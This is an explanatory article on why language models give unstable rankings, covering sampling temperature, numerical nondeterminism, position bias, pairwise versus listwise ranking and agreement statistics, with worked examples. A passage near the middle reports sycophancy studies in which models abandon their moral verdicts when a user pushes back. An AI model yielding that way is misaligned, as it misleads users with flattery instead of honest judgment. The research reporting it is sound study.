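# Why language models change the order of ranked lists, and how giving reasons affects stability

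## What it means for a language model to rank, and how two rankings are compared

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text. Further training turns it into a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions. People use these systems to rank search results by relevance, job applicants by suitability and patients by urgency. Researchers and journalists also ask them to rank values, public figures or countries in order to learn about the model itself. For example, someone asks a chatbot to arrange honesty, fairness, loyalty, freedom and kindness from most to least important, then publishes the resulting order as what the chatbot values.

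Jordan Loewen-Colón, who teaches AI ethics and policy at Queen's University in Canada, ran a more elaborate version with colleagues, described in the Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*. They asked nine popular AI systems to rank their own values using the Core Values Finder, a questionnaire that covers 19 values and is normally given to people. Care for everyone, as opposed to care for the individual, ranked first most often. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek leaned towards following rules, while Grok and Llama leaned towards self-direction. Based on these results, which date from February 2025, Loewen-Colón tentatively suggested using Grok or Llama for brainstorming and one of the rule-followers for medicine. He also warned that giving the same bot the same prompt can produce "a bunch of different answers". If so, a ranking of values may depend on the occasion as much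 as on the system, and advice based on it is reliable only to the extent that the ranking is repeatable.

### How chance enters an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

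Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, whose probability approaches one as T approaches zero.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the tokens are the names of four values and the model is about to write the first line of its list. The middle column below gives the paper's probabilities for the leading token. The right-hand column, calculated from the paper's numbers, gives the chance that two separate runs begin with the same value, which is the sum of the four squared probabilities.

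| Temperature | Probability of the leading token | Chance that two runs start alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.32 |

The scores are the same in all three rows, so at a temperature of 1, even a model with a clear and unchanging favourite will put different values first in two lists slightly more than half the time. This also affects later positions, because the model computes the second value from text that includes the first.

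Users cannot always reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. Setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model launched in October, can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, includes a small check of whether outputs repeat. Two runs of the same prompt, both with the temperature nominally at zero, reached the same correct value by derivations that differed token by token. The model gave the same answer if one compares the results, but not if one compares the text. For rankings, it is natural to compare the order and ignore the surrounding words.

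### Lists and pairwise choices

A language model can produce a ranking from one prompt or from many. In the listwise format, the model sees all the items at once and returns them in order. *LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026), a system for sorting database entries by criteria in plain language, uses a typical listwise prompt. The prompt contains ten numbered documents, a query, and an instruction to list the document numbers in order of relevance.

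In the pairwise format, the model picks between two items at a time, and a statistical procedure combines many such picks into a ranking. The Center for AI Safety uses this format for its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a public site on how leading models rank prominent people, companies and countries. One question asks which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. The Center gives the model every pair twice, once in each order, so that any bias toward the first or second position cancels out. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, the mathematics behind chess ratings, which gives each name a strength score that is higher for names that win more of their match-ups. The prompt instructs the model to write a brief reason before it chooses, and the site has no rankings made without reasons for comparison.

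Pairs are laborious. Ten items make 45 pairs, or 90 questions with both orders, where the listwise format needs one prompt. For the 3,302 values that *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks with a Bradley–Terry model, a full round of pairs would come to about 5.4 million. (A model can also rate each item separately on a scale, which need not produce the same order as choices do.)

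Pairwise picks have a further peculiarity, which is that they may not form a ranking at all. A model can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count these circular triads in the judgments of three models that had to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Their measure of consistency within one run is

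ζ = 1 − (circular triads found) / (largest possible number of circular triads)

and it equals 1 when the picks contain no contradiction. They insist on keeping this apart from agreement between runs, and two imaginary judges make the reason plain. One shuffles the candidates at random before each run and then answers every pair according to the shuffled order: it never contradicts itself within a run, and its rankings from different runs have nothing to do with each other. Another repeats the same circular picks every time, so that its runs agree perfectly and each of them is incoherent. The split shows up in real models too. Llama did best on consistency within a run and Qwen did best on agreement between runs, so the word "consistent" would have favoured either one, depending on what the speaker meant by it.

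### Repeat agreement and baseline agreement

The baseline ranking is the order a model gives in answer to the plain question. Repeat agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Baseline agreement is how often its answer to a changed question matches its answer to the plain one. The change might be a new wording, a shuffled list or a request for reasons.

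A model can have perfect repeat agreement and zero baseline agreement. Suppose the plain question produces the order A B C D E in ten out of ten runs, and the same question with a request for reasons produces B A C D E in ten out of ten. Repeat agreement is 100% for both prompts, but baseline agreement on the full order is zero. The request for reasons changed the ranking without making it less stable. An experimenter who repeated only the version with reasons would report a perfectly stable ranking and not learn that the plain question produces a different one.

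Low repeat agreement lowers baseline agreement even when the change to the question has no effect. If a model puts A first in 80% of runs and B first in the other 20%, two runs of the identical question have the same top item 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If a reworded question then matches the baseline answer 68% of the time, the rewording has had no detectable effect, but reporting only that the answer changed in nearly a third of cases would suggest otherwise.

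Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) make this kind of check in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* before they interpret anything else. They gave eight models two surveys of beliefs about the world, ten times each. On the longer survey, which had 42 questions, two runs of the same model selected different options 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two different models differed 22% of the time. Every model therefore agreed with itself more than with the others, but one run of DeepSeek V4 Flash is a rather poor guide to the next. The 13% is probably not all due to chance, because the researchers reshuffled the options on every call, and some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options.

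They tested rewording on the other survey, which has 18 items. The paraphrased items reproduced the models' scores almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. Single answers may still have changed, because each score averages several items over ten runs, and answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out. Because the surveys differ, subtracting one result from the other would not show how much rewording adds to the changes that occur by chance.

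### Measures of agreement between two orders

So far, "the same answer" has mostly meant the same full order or the same top item. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and under an exact-match test, swapping the last two items counts as just as large a change as reversing the whole list. Researchers therefore use measures that give partial credit for similar orders.

Kendall's tau goes through every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. With n items, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite order,

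τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that nine pairs in ten are in the same order.

Spearman's rho looks at how far each item has moved. If dᵢ is the difference between the two positions of item i, and there are no ties,

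ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The squares make one long move cost more than several short ones.

Top-choice agreement is the share of comparisons in which both rankings put the same item first. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k items that the two rankings have in common, regardless of the order of those items.

The table compares four possible answers with the baseline A B C D E.

| Answer | Tau | Rho | Same top choice | Top-3 overlap |
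|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.9 | no | 3 of 3 |
| A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.9 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| C B A E D | 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 3 of 3 |
| E A B C D | 0.2 | 0.0 | no | 2 of 3 |

B A C D E and A B C E D each differ from the baseline, A B C D E, by one swapped pair out of ten, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both. In each ranking two items have moved by one position, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The two answers are equally close to the baseline by either coefficient, but B A C D E changes the most important value, while A B C E D only exchanges the two least important ones. That difference is what mainly matters to anyone who wants to report what a chatbot puts first.

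The lower rows have the same tau, because each has four pairs out of order, but their rho values differ. In E A B C D, one item has moved from last place to first. That move contributes 16 to the sum of squared rank differences, which totals 20 and brings rho down to zero. C B A E D has perfect top-3 overlap, although its top three items are in reverse order.

Tau also depends on the length of the list. Swapping two neighbouring items lowers it from 1 to 0.33 in a list of three, 0.8 in a list of five and 0.96 in a list of ten, so the same tau does not mean the same amount of reordering when the lists differ in length.

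The choice of measure can change how stable a ranking looks. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) ranks eleven models by how well they follow instructions, then ranks them again after rewording the instructions. (No model does the ranking here, but the arithmetic is the same.) Under the most disruptive wording, only about 24% of the model pairs reversed, but first place went from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two top threes shared just one model. The paper reports that overlap as 0.20 because it divides by the five models that appear in either top three. Dividing by k, as above, gives 0.33. A study of stability therefore has to name its measure and, for top-k overlap, state k and the divisor.

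### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

The meaning of each of these measures depends on where the comparison ranking comes from. Tau, for example, measures accuracy when that ranking is the correct order and stability when it is an earlier answer from the same model. To test accuracy, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, had models sort ten arithmetic expressions by value and ten words alphabetically, tasks with an indisputable correct order. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, typically reached a tau of about 0.84 on the arithmetic and 0.90 on the words.

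A model can be stable without being accurate, since it may repeat the same mistake every time. For this reason, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeats multiple-choice questions and measures separately whether the model picks the same letter as before and whether that letter is correct.

When a question has a correct answer, that answer can also show which of two conflicting responses is wrong. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked open models with up to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs on ten kinds of fact, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two rivers is longer. Separately, they asked the models for the figures themselves. The models' choices often contradicted the figures they gave. Checking both against the true values showed that the models would have got more pairs right if they had followed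 their own figures.

Ranking documents by relevance falls in between, because its reference answers come from human judges. Tang and colleagues caution that errors in those judgments can make the results harder to interpret. When a model departs from the reference order, the model may occasionally be right.

Rankings of values and tastes have no reference order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses scenarios in which both courses of action are legitimate and no answer key exists. Didenko and colleagues argue that a score on such items is meaningful only if it does not change much with the role the model plays, the topic, the language or the temperature. Only three of the fourteen earlier instruments they reviewed report any reliability statistic, so users of the other eleven cannot tell whether the scores are stable.

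A ranking of values can be stable without being correct. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. If a model consistently ranks cities by size incorrectly, anyone can find the error by checking the census. No comparable record exists for ranking honesty against kindness, so a researcher can only test whether the order stays the same when the question is repeated or asked in a different form.

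## Why the same question can return a different order

Even when a chatbot's scores for five values stay the same, the order of its list can change because random sampling sometimes picks a lower-scored value ahead of a higher-scored one. This happens more often when the scores are close together. Two items with nearly equal scores are the most likely to swap, since even a small disturbance can reverse their order.

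### How weights turn into an order

In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength score of each item is a positive weight w. When a language model chooses between A and B, the chance that it picks A is

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Equal weights make the choice a coin flip, and weights of 4 and 1 give A an 80% chance.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole lists. An item's chance of first place is its share of the total weight. The winner then leaves the pool, and the remaining items compete for second place in the same way. For three items,

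P(A, then B, then C) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C)

The last place needs no draw because only one item is left. Each pick limits the later ones, so if a weak item takes first place by chance, the strongest item can rank no higher than second.

Suppose honesty and kindness each have a weight of 4, fairness has 1, and freedom and loyalty each have 0.5. The weights add up to 10, so honesty and kindness each come first in 40% of runs, fairness in 10%, and freedom and loyalty in 5% each. Two runs agree on the first item with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.335.

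Honesty comes first with probability 4/10, and kindness then takes second place with probability 4/6, so 27% of lists start with honesty followed by kindness. The reverse order is equally common, so these two values fill the top two places in 53% of lists. Which values make the top two is more stable than their order, so it is more reliable to report that honesty and kindness are this model's leading values than that honesty comes first.

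Lowering the temperature helps with only part of this. Each softmax weight is exp(z / T), so halving the temperature T squares every weight. Weights of 4, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 become 16, 16, 1, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Outcome | Original temperature | Half the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree on the first item | 34% | 46% |
| Honesty and kindness fill the top two places | 53% | 87% |
| Honesty first, kindness second | 27% | 44% |
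| Honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom, loyalty, in that order | 7% | 15% |

The lower temperature widens the gap in probability between the strong items and the weak ones, but honesty and kindness remain equally likely, so agreement on the first item cannot exceed 50% at any temperature above zero.

These formulas only approximate real models. Once the first item is in the text, the scores of the remaining items can shift, so their proportions may change. The formulas also assume that every run uses the same set of item weights, but a mixture of orderings would use several sets.

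### Why temperature zero does not settle a near-tie

Suppose honesty has a weight of 4.04 and kindness a weight of 4. At a temperature of 1, the model picks honesty over kindness 50.2% of the time. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), it picks honesty every time, as it would if honesty's weight were 400. Ten identical lists at temperature zero therefore show which item has the higher weight, but not whether the difference is large enough to keep the order the same when the question changes slightly.

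Identical requests can produce different text even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

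The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers is affected by how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A popular explanation instead blames parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time.

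When the company replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

These rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only where two tokens have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured their effect on a small model with half a billion parameters. Running the model in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed its top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 points in a text (0.19%), while running it alone a second time changed none. At all 62 points, the two leading scores differed by less than 0.05, so the top token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of the 32,640 points were that close.

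A rate of 0.19% per token is nearly negligible for a bare list, but the chance of a change grows with the length of the answer. If changes were independent, a 20-token list would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the rest of the text can diverge after a single changed token.

The number format strongly affects how much a model's output varies between computing set-ups. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, using greedy decoding on several set-ups. The text of over 90% of answers diverged at some point between set-ups in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits. Diverging text can still reach the same final result, so these figures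 are an upper limit on how often the results changed.

Better arithmetic makes a model order two nearly tied items the same way each time, but it doesn't widen the gap between them. A model that puts honesty 0.01 points ahead of kindness will list honesty first every time it gets the same question, though a slightly different question may still reverse them.

### How often models repeat themselves on questions of value

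Measured agreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question ranges from almost none to almost perfect. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each question ten times. In a 40-item questionnaire, the models rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled a described person. In 1,613 scenarios, they chose between two actions that serve conflicting values. The table gives the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

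| Model | Six-point questionnaire | Choice of two actions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B changed its answer to every questionnaire item and to none of the scenarios, so instability is not a fixed property of a model. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options is part of the reason. On a six-point scale, neighbouring answers such as 4 and 5 can easily be nearly tied. The models' stated confidence did not always match how stable their answers were.

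The measure is also harsh. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Its flip rate would therefore be 40%, even though any two of its answers agree at least 90% of the time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found a similar contrast between tasks. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, five times on each question at a temperature of 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on a mathematical reasoning task, but gave inconsistent answers to over half of the questions on a task that asks which emoji goes with a tweet. A maths problem has one answer that should score far above the rest, while several emoji may suit the same tweet about equally well and so have nearly tied scores. Both models still tended to favour one emoji answer over the others, and that answer was often wrong.

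*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found much higher agreement. The study tested eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user who disagrees. Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang presented 240 short first-person accounts and asked whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. They collected 33 answers per account from each model at the provider's default temperature, 21 with the two options in one order and 12 with the order reversed. In 82.7% of account-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same.

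These models may look so much steadier than the small ones because they are larger and newer, and because they chose between two options instead of the questionnaire's six. Another possible reason is that most of the accounts seem to have been easy to judge. In one, the narrator pours water on a man's open wound to clean it, and Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its first answers. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

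The 82.7% does not carry over to ranked lists. Five items make ten pairs, and the full order repeats only if every pair keeps its order. If each pair had an 82.7% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the full order would repeat 15% of the time. Pairs within one list are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a model can be very consistent on single choices and much less consistent on complete orders. Ranking also requires comparisons between items that are all good, such as honesty and kindness, and these are likely to be closer than comparisons between right and wrong.

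Huang and Zhang also provide direct evidence that outside influence has the most effect on near-ties. They told the models that a user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict. This moved a model's verdicts about 40 percentage points more where its own answers had been split, with at least 4 of 21 on the minority side, than where they had been unanimous. An account that was a close call for one model was often easy for another. Even on accounts where its 21 answers had all agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often under this pressure than without it.

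### Repeated lists of brands

The largest collections of repeated lists come from marketing, where companies want to know whether chatbots recommend them. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the audience research company SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers, ran 2,961 prompts asking for recommendations. ChatGPT and Google's AI search repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. How often a brand appeared over many runs was more consistent than its position, as the five-value example predicts.

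An exact match is a strict test because the model decides which brands to include and how many. Researchers often use Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of brands in both lists divided by the number in either. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) put 250 questions to three models five times each and found similarities of 0.79 to 0.84 between runs. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) cites a range of 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated runs of the same model on the same day. One likely reason for the gap is that the first study tracked 50 brands and the second had a catalogue of 533, which leaves more room for obscure brands that appear in one run but not another.

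Whether this much variation matters depends on what is being compared. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the answers to the 250 questions and counted how many of the tracked brands each answer named. About 16% of the variation in these counts came from differences between runs, and the rest from differences between questions and models, so one or two runs were enough to tell the questions apart. Five runs were not enough to tell apart five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, put to Gemini, because the versions were so similar that chance variation hid any differences between them. Even after averaging the five runs, only about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between the versions, with a 95% interval from 0 to 52%.

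These counts contain no information about order. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits, and an earlier version of the paper gave reliability figures that turned out to come from synthetic data. The numbers above are from the corrected version.

### The repeated-question control

Baseline agreement means little without repeat agreement beside it, so every test of rewording needs a control that repeats the original question unchanged.

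In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return each answer in a strict machine-readable format. Every model ran a base prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each, at a temperature of 0.2. The three runs of the base prompt serve as the control.

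For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the categories chosen under a paraphrase and under the base prompt often matched in more than 90% of cases. The remaining differences are evidence that paraphrasing changed the categories only if repeated runs of the base prompt matched each other more often than that. The effect on format was too large to be explained by chance. Averaged over the three runs, Llama-3-8B gave usable output in 95% of cases under the base prompt and 15% under one of the paraphrases.

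The control has to measure agreement the same way as the test. Maiti and Chowdhury compare base and paraphrase answers in pairs, but their control counts an item as stable only if all three base runs agree. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time and three runs only 73%. Comparing a three-run control with a two-run test therefore overstates the variation due to chance and can hide a real effect of wording.

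Other comparisons also need a baseline from repeated runs. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* reports a similarity of 0.35 between brand lists from two providers. We can tell that switching providers changes the list more than asking again does only because the paper also reports a similarity of 0.50 to 0.61 for repeats. To measure sycophancy, Huang and Zhang replay every conversation without the user's objection and subtract the changes that still occur. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its earlier answer in up to 26% of these replays, and without the subtraction those changes would have been counted as sycophancy.

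Repeating the same prompt can also rule out chance as the cause of a changed answer. When Du and colleagues asked Mistral-7B each question on the values questionnaire ten times, its answer never changed. Its answers were just as stable within each slightly altered version of the prompts, but they matched the original answers only about 21% of the time.

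## How the order of the items in the question changes the ranking

When a language model ranks five values, its ranking often depends on the presentation order, which is the order of the items in the question. This happens even though changing the order doesn't change what the question means. Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the list. Repeating the question in the same order does not expose this bias, because the bias pushes every answer in the same direction. For example, a model that always picks the first of two items has perfect repeat agreement because it gives the same answer each time.

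### Why a model does not read a list as a set

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each text. Chatbots use a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In the list "honesty, fairness, loyalty, freedom, kindness", the network therefore has information about the other four values when it processes "kindness" but not when it processes "honesty".

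The mask also gives early items more routes to the last token. "Honesty" can affect it directly, through "fairness", or through "fairness" and then "loyalty", while "freedom" has only a few routes. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network made of attention alone, the first token's share of what reaches the last token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about.

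To illustrate this, suppose each value is one token, the text ends with "kindness", and each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the last token is a mixture of 20% of each value. The middle column shows the mixture after two layers. In the right-hand column, each token keeps half of its own content in every layer and takes the other half from attention.

| Value, in order of presentation | Attention only | Half of the content kept |
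|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 46% | 21% |
| Fairness | 26% | 16% |
| Loyalty | 16% | 14% |
| Freedom | 9% | 12% |
| Kindness | 4% | 36% |

Real transformers are closer to the right-hand column, because each layer adds its output to what a token already holds. They also have positional encodings, which supply information about where each token stands and often give nearby tokens more weight than distant ones. Both features favour recent text, while the mask favours early text. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer as

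R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention proportions, including the effect of the mask and the positional encoding, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight of attention in that layer. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a prediction of how much each position influences the next token. The team compared this prediction with the measured influence in ten open models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, where influence means how much a slight change to an input token shifts the probability of the model's next token. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of the text counting most. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory based on attention alone.

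The theory explains why position matters, but it cannot predict which item will benefit. An item's strong influence on the next token may raise or lower its rank, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. The direction of position bias also varies between models and prompts in ways the architecture alone does not predict.

### The pull of labels

Items in a question usually carry labels such as A and B or 1 and 2, and a model can favour a label regardless of the item attached to it. One possible reason is that "A" is a more common token than "D" in English text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers of a teaching exam through all four slots and found that some models avoided option D. This experiment cannot show whether those models avoided the letter or the last position, because the last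 answer was always labelled D.

An experimenter can separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its label by changing the labels and keeping the order fixed. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), a study of models that pick from lists of up to 160 candidates, reversed the candidates' index numbers. Most models still picked from near the front of the list, so position affected their choices more than the index numbers did.

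Removing the labels doesn't make the question neutral either. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined a related task, in which models write multiple-choice questions and decide where to put the correct answer. When the options had letter labels, Llama models often put the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models preferred B. Removing the labels shifted it towards first place across models, revealing a preference for the first position that the letters had suppressed.

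### A choice formula with a position term

If each item's score s is the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry weight, the chance that A beats B is σ(s_A − s_B), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Position bias adds one term:

P(first item chosen) = σ(k(s₁ − s₂) + a)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the items shown first and second, k sets how strongly a difference in score affects the choice, and a is the position term. A positive a favours the first item and a negative a the second. If the first item is always labelled A and the second B, a also includes any effect of the letters themselves.

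Suppose that honesty's score exceeds kindness's, that k times the difference is 0.5, and that the position term a is 1. Honesty wins with probability σ(0.5 + 1) = 82% when it comes first and σ(0.5 − 1) = 38% when it comes second. An experimenter who uses only one order will therefore report that the model prefers whichever value came first. Averaged over both orders, honesty wins 60% of the time, which is close to the 62% that the formula gives without the position term and still favours honesty.

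Lowering the temperature makes the order effect worse. It divides the gap and the position term by the same number, so their ratio stays the same but the choice becomes more extreme. At half the temperature, honesty wins 95% of the time when listed first and 27% when listed second. At temperature zero, the item listed first always wins, so honesty averages exactly 50% over both orders and its small lead no longer shows in the data.

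Lehmann and colleagues had models compare pairs of entities, such as cities or rivers, and fitted a similar logistic regression. It predicted whether a model would name the first or second entity from two surface cues: which entity was more popular, and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". Because the regression predicted first or second, it could also pick up a preference for either position. For the smallest models, it predicted the choices better than the figures the models gave for the entities did.

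They also measured each cue separately, on a subset of questions in which the cues varied independently. The order of mention was the strongest of the three cues in all ten models. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model favoured. For a model with overall accuracy close to 50%, that means about 67% in one order and 33% in the other, or a position term of about 0.7. In the largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the models' own figures had more influence.

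### Swap tests of judges

A swap test gives the model each pair of items twice, once in each order. If the model picks the same position both times, it has picked a different item each time, so its two answers contradict each other.

Some of these contradictions are due to chance. With a scaled gap of 0.5 and no position bias, a model that samples its answers picks the same slot twice in 47% of pairs. Adding a position term of a = 1 raises the rate to only 58%, so the total is a poor measure of position bias. The direction of the contradictions is more informative, because without position bias they divide evenly between the two slots. With a = 1, the model picks the first slot twice in 51% of pairs and the second slot twice in 7%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is e²ᵃ, whatever the gap between the items.

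*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports order effects in both directions. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four models judged which summary was better in 1,200 pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers first brought all the summaries to about the same length, because longer ones had been winning 74% of the comparisons. They also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries.

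| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

The slot determined the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight settings, judges favoured the slot next to the article. This was the first slot when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. DeepSeek-V3.1 overwhelmingly preferred the first summary in one layout but preferred the second in the other, so testing only one layout would give a misleading picture of its preference. The position term therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an experimenter who changes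 the prompt has to measure it again.

GPT-OSS-120b's contradictions, by contrast, split almost evenly when the summaries came first, 11% to 12%, as expected by chance. The judges ran at temperature zero, but Zarei and colleagues note that this does not make the two reasoning models deterministic.

Judges' preferences were rarely circular when they did not change with the order of the summaries. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries of the same article where, for each of the three pairs, a judge picked the same winner in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a circular preference. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets per setting qualified, so most sets could not be checked for circular preferences.

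*The Coin Flip Judge?*, a smaller test from 2026, used 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first in 72% of cases, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 59%, which could be chance with so few questions. Detecting a bias of that size would take a larger test.

### Sooner or later rewards

Position bias can also look like indifference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models 960 investment questions. Each question offered $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. When the question mentioned no deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B kept the same preference after the two options were swapped.

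Other versions of the question gave a deadline. If it fell one to five years ahead, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, so the question had a right answer. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 47% to 53% of the time. Its choices followed the position of the options rather than varying at random. The size of the reward and the format of the labels made almost no difference. In the formula, when the position term is large and the gap is near zero, nearly every choice goes to the same slot, so averaging over both orders gives about 50%.

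The same model therefore had a stable preference between the two payments in one version of the question and almost none in another. A single test for position bias using the plain question would not have shown this difference.

Among the 30 models, only leading ones such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right in 95% to 100% of cases, choosing the payment that could arrive in time. Position bias can therefore have had only a small effect on their choices. If each option comes first equally often, a model that chooses by position is wrong half the time, so a model that is right in 95% of cases can be choosing by position in at most 10% of them. This limit comes from a question with a clear answer, so it is weak evidence of how these models would choose between two defensible answers.

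### Why close calls suffer most

The table shows the formula's results for gaps of different sizes, with a position term of 1. In the top row, the two items are equal, so either can count as the better one.

| Scaled gap | Better item wins when first | Better item wins when second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
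| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% |

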